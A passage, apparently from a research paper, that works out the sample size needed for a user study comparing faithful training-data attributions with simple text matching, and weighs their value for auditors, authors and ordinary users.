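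The test would need more people than most studies so far. In the bird experiment, showing people similar images lowered the share of correct answers they kept after bad advice by 9.5 percentage points, with large differences between individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a study needs about 130 people per group, or 650 for five groups, and more if it corrects for multiple comparisons. Auditors and authors would be harder to recruit in these numbers than online workers, but they could do only the tasks that matter to them. If faithful attributions were better than text matches for predicting the effect of removing training data, but no better for deciding whether to trust an output, they would be worth their cost to an auditor or an author, while a text search would be enough for an ordinary user.
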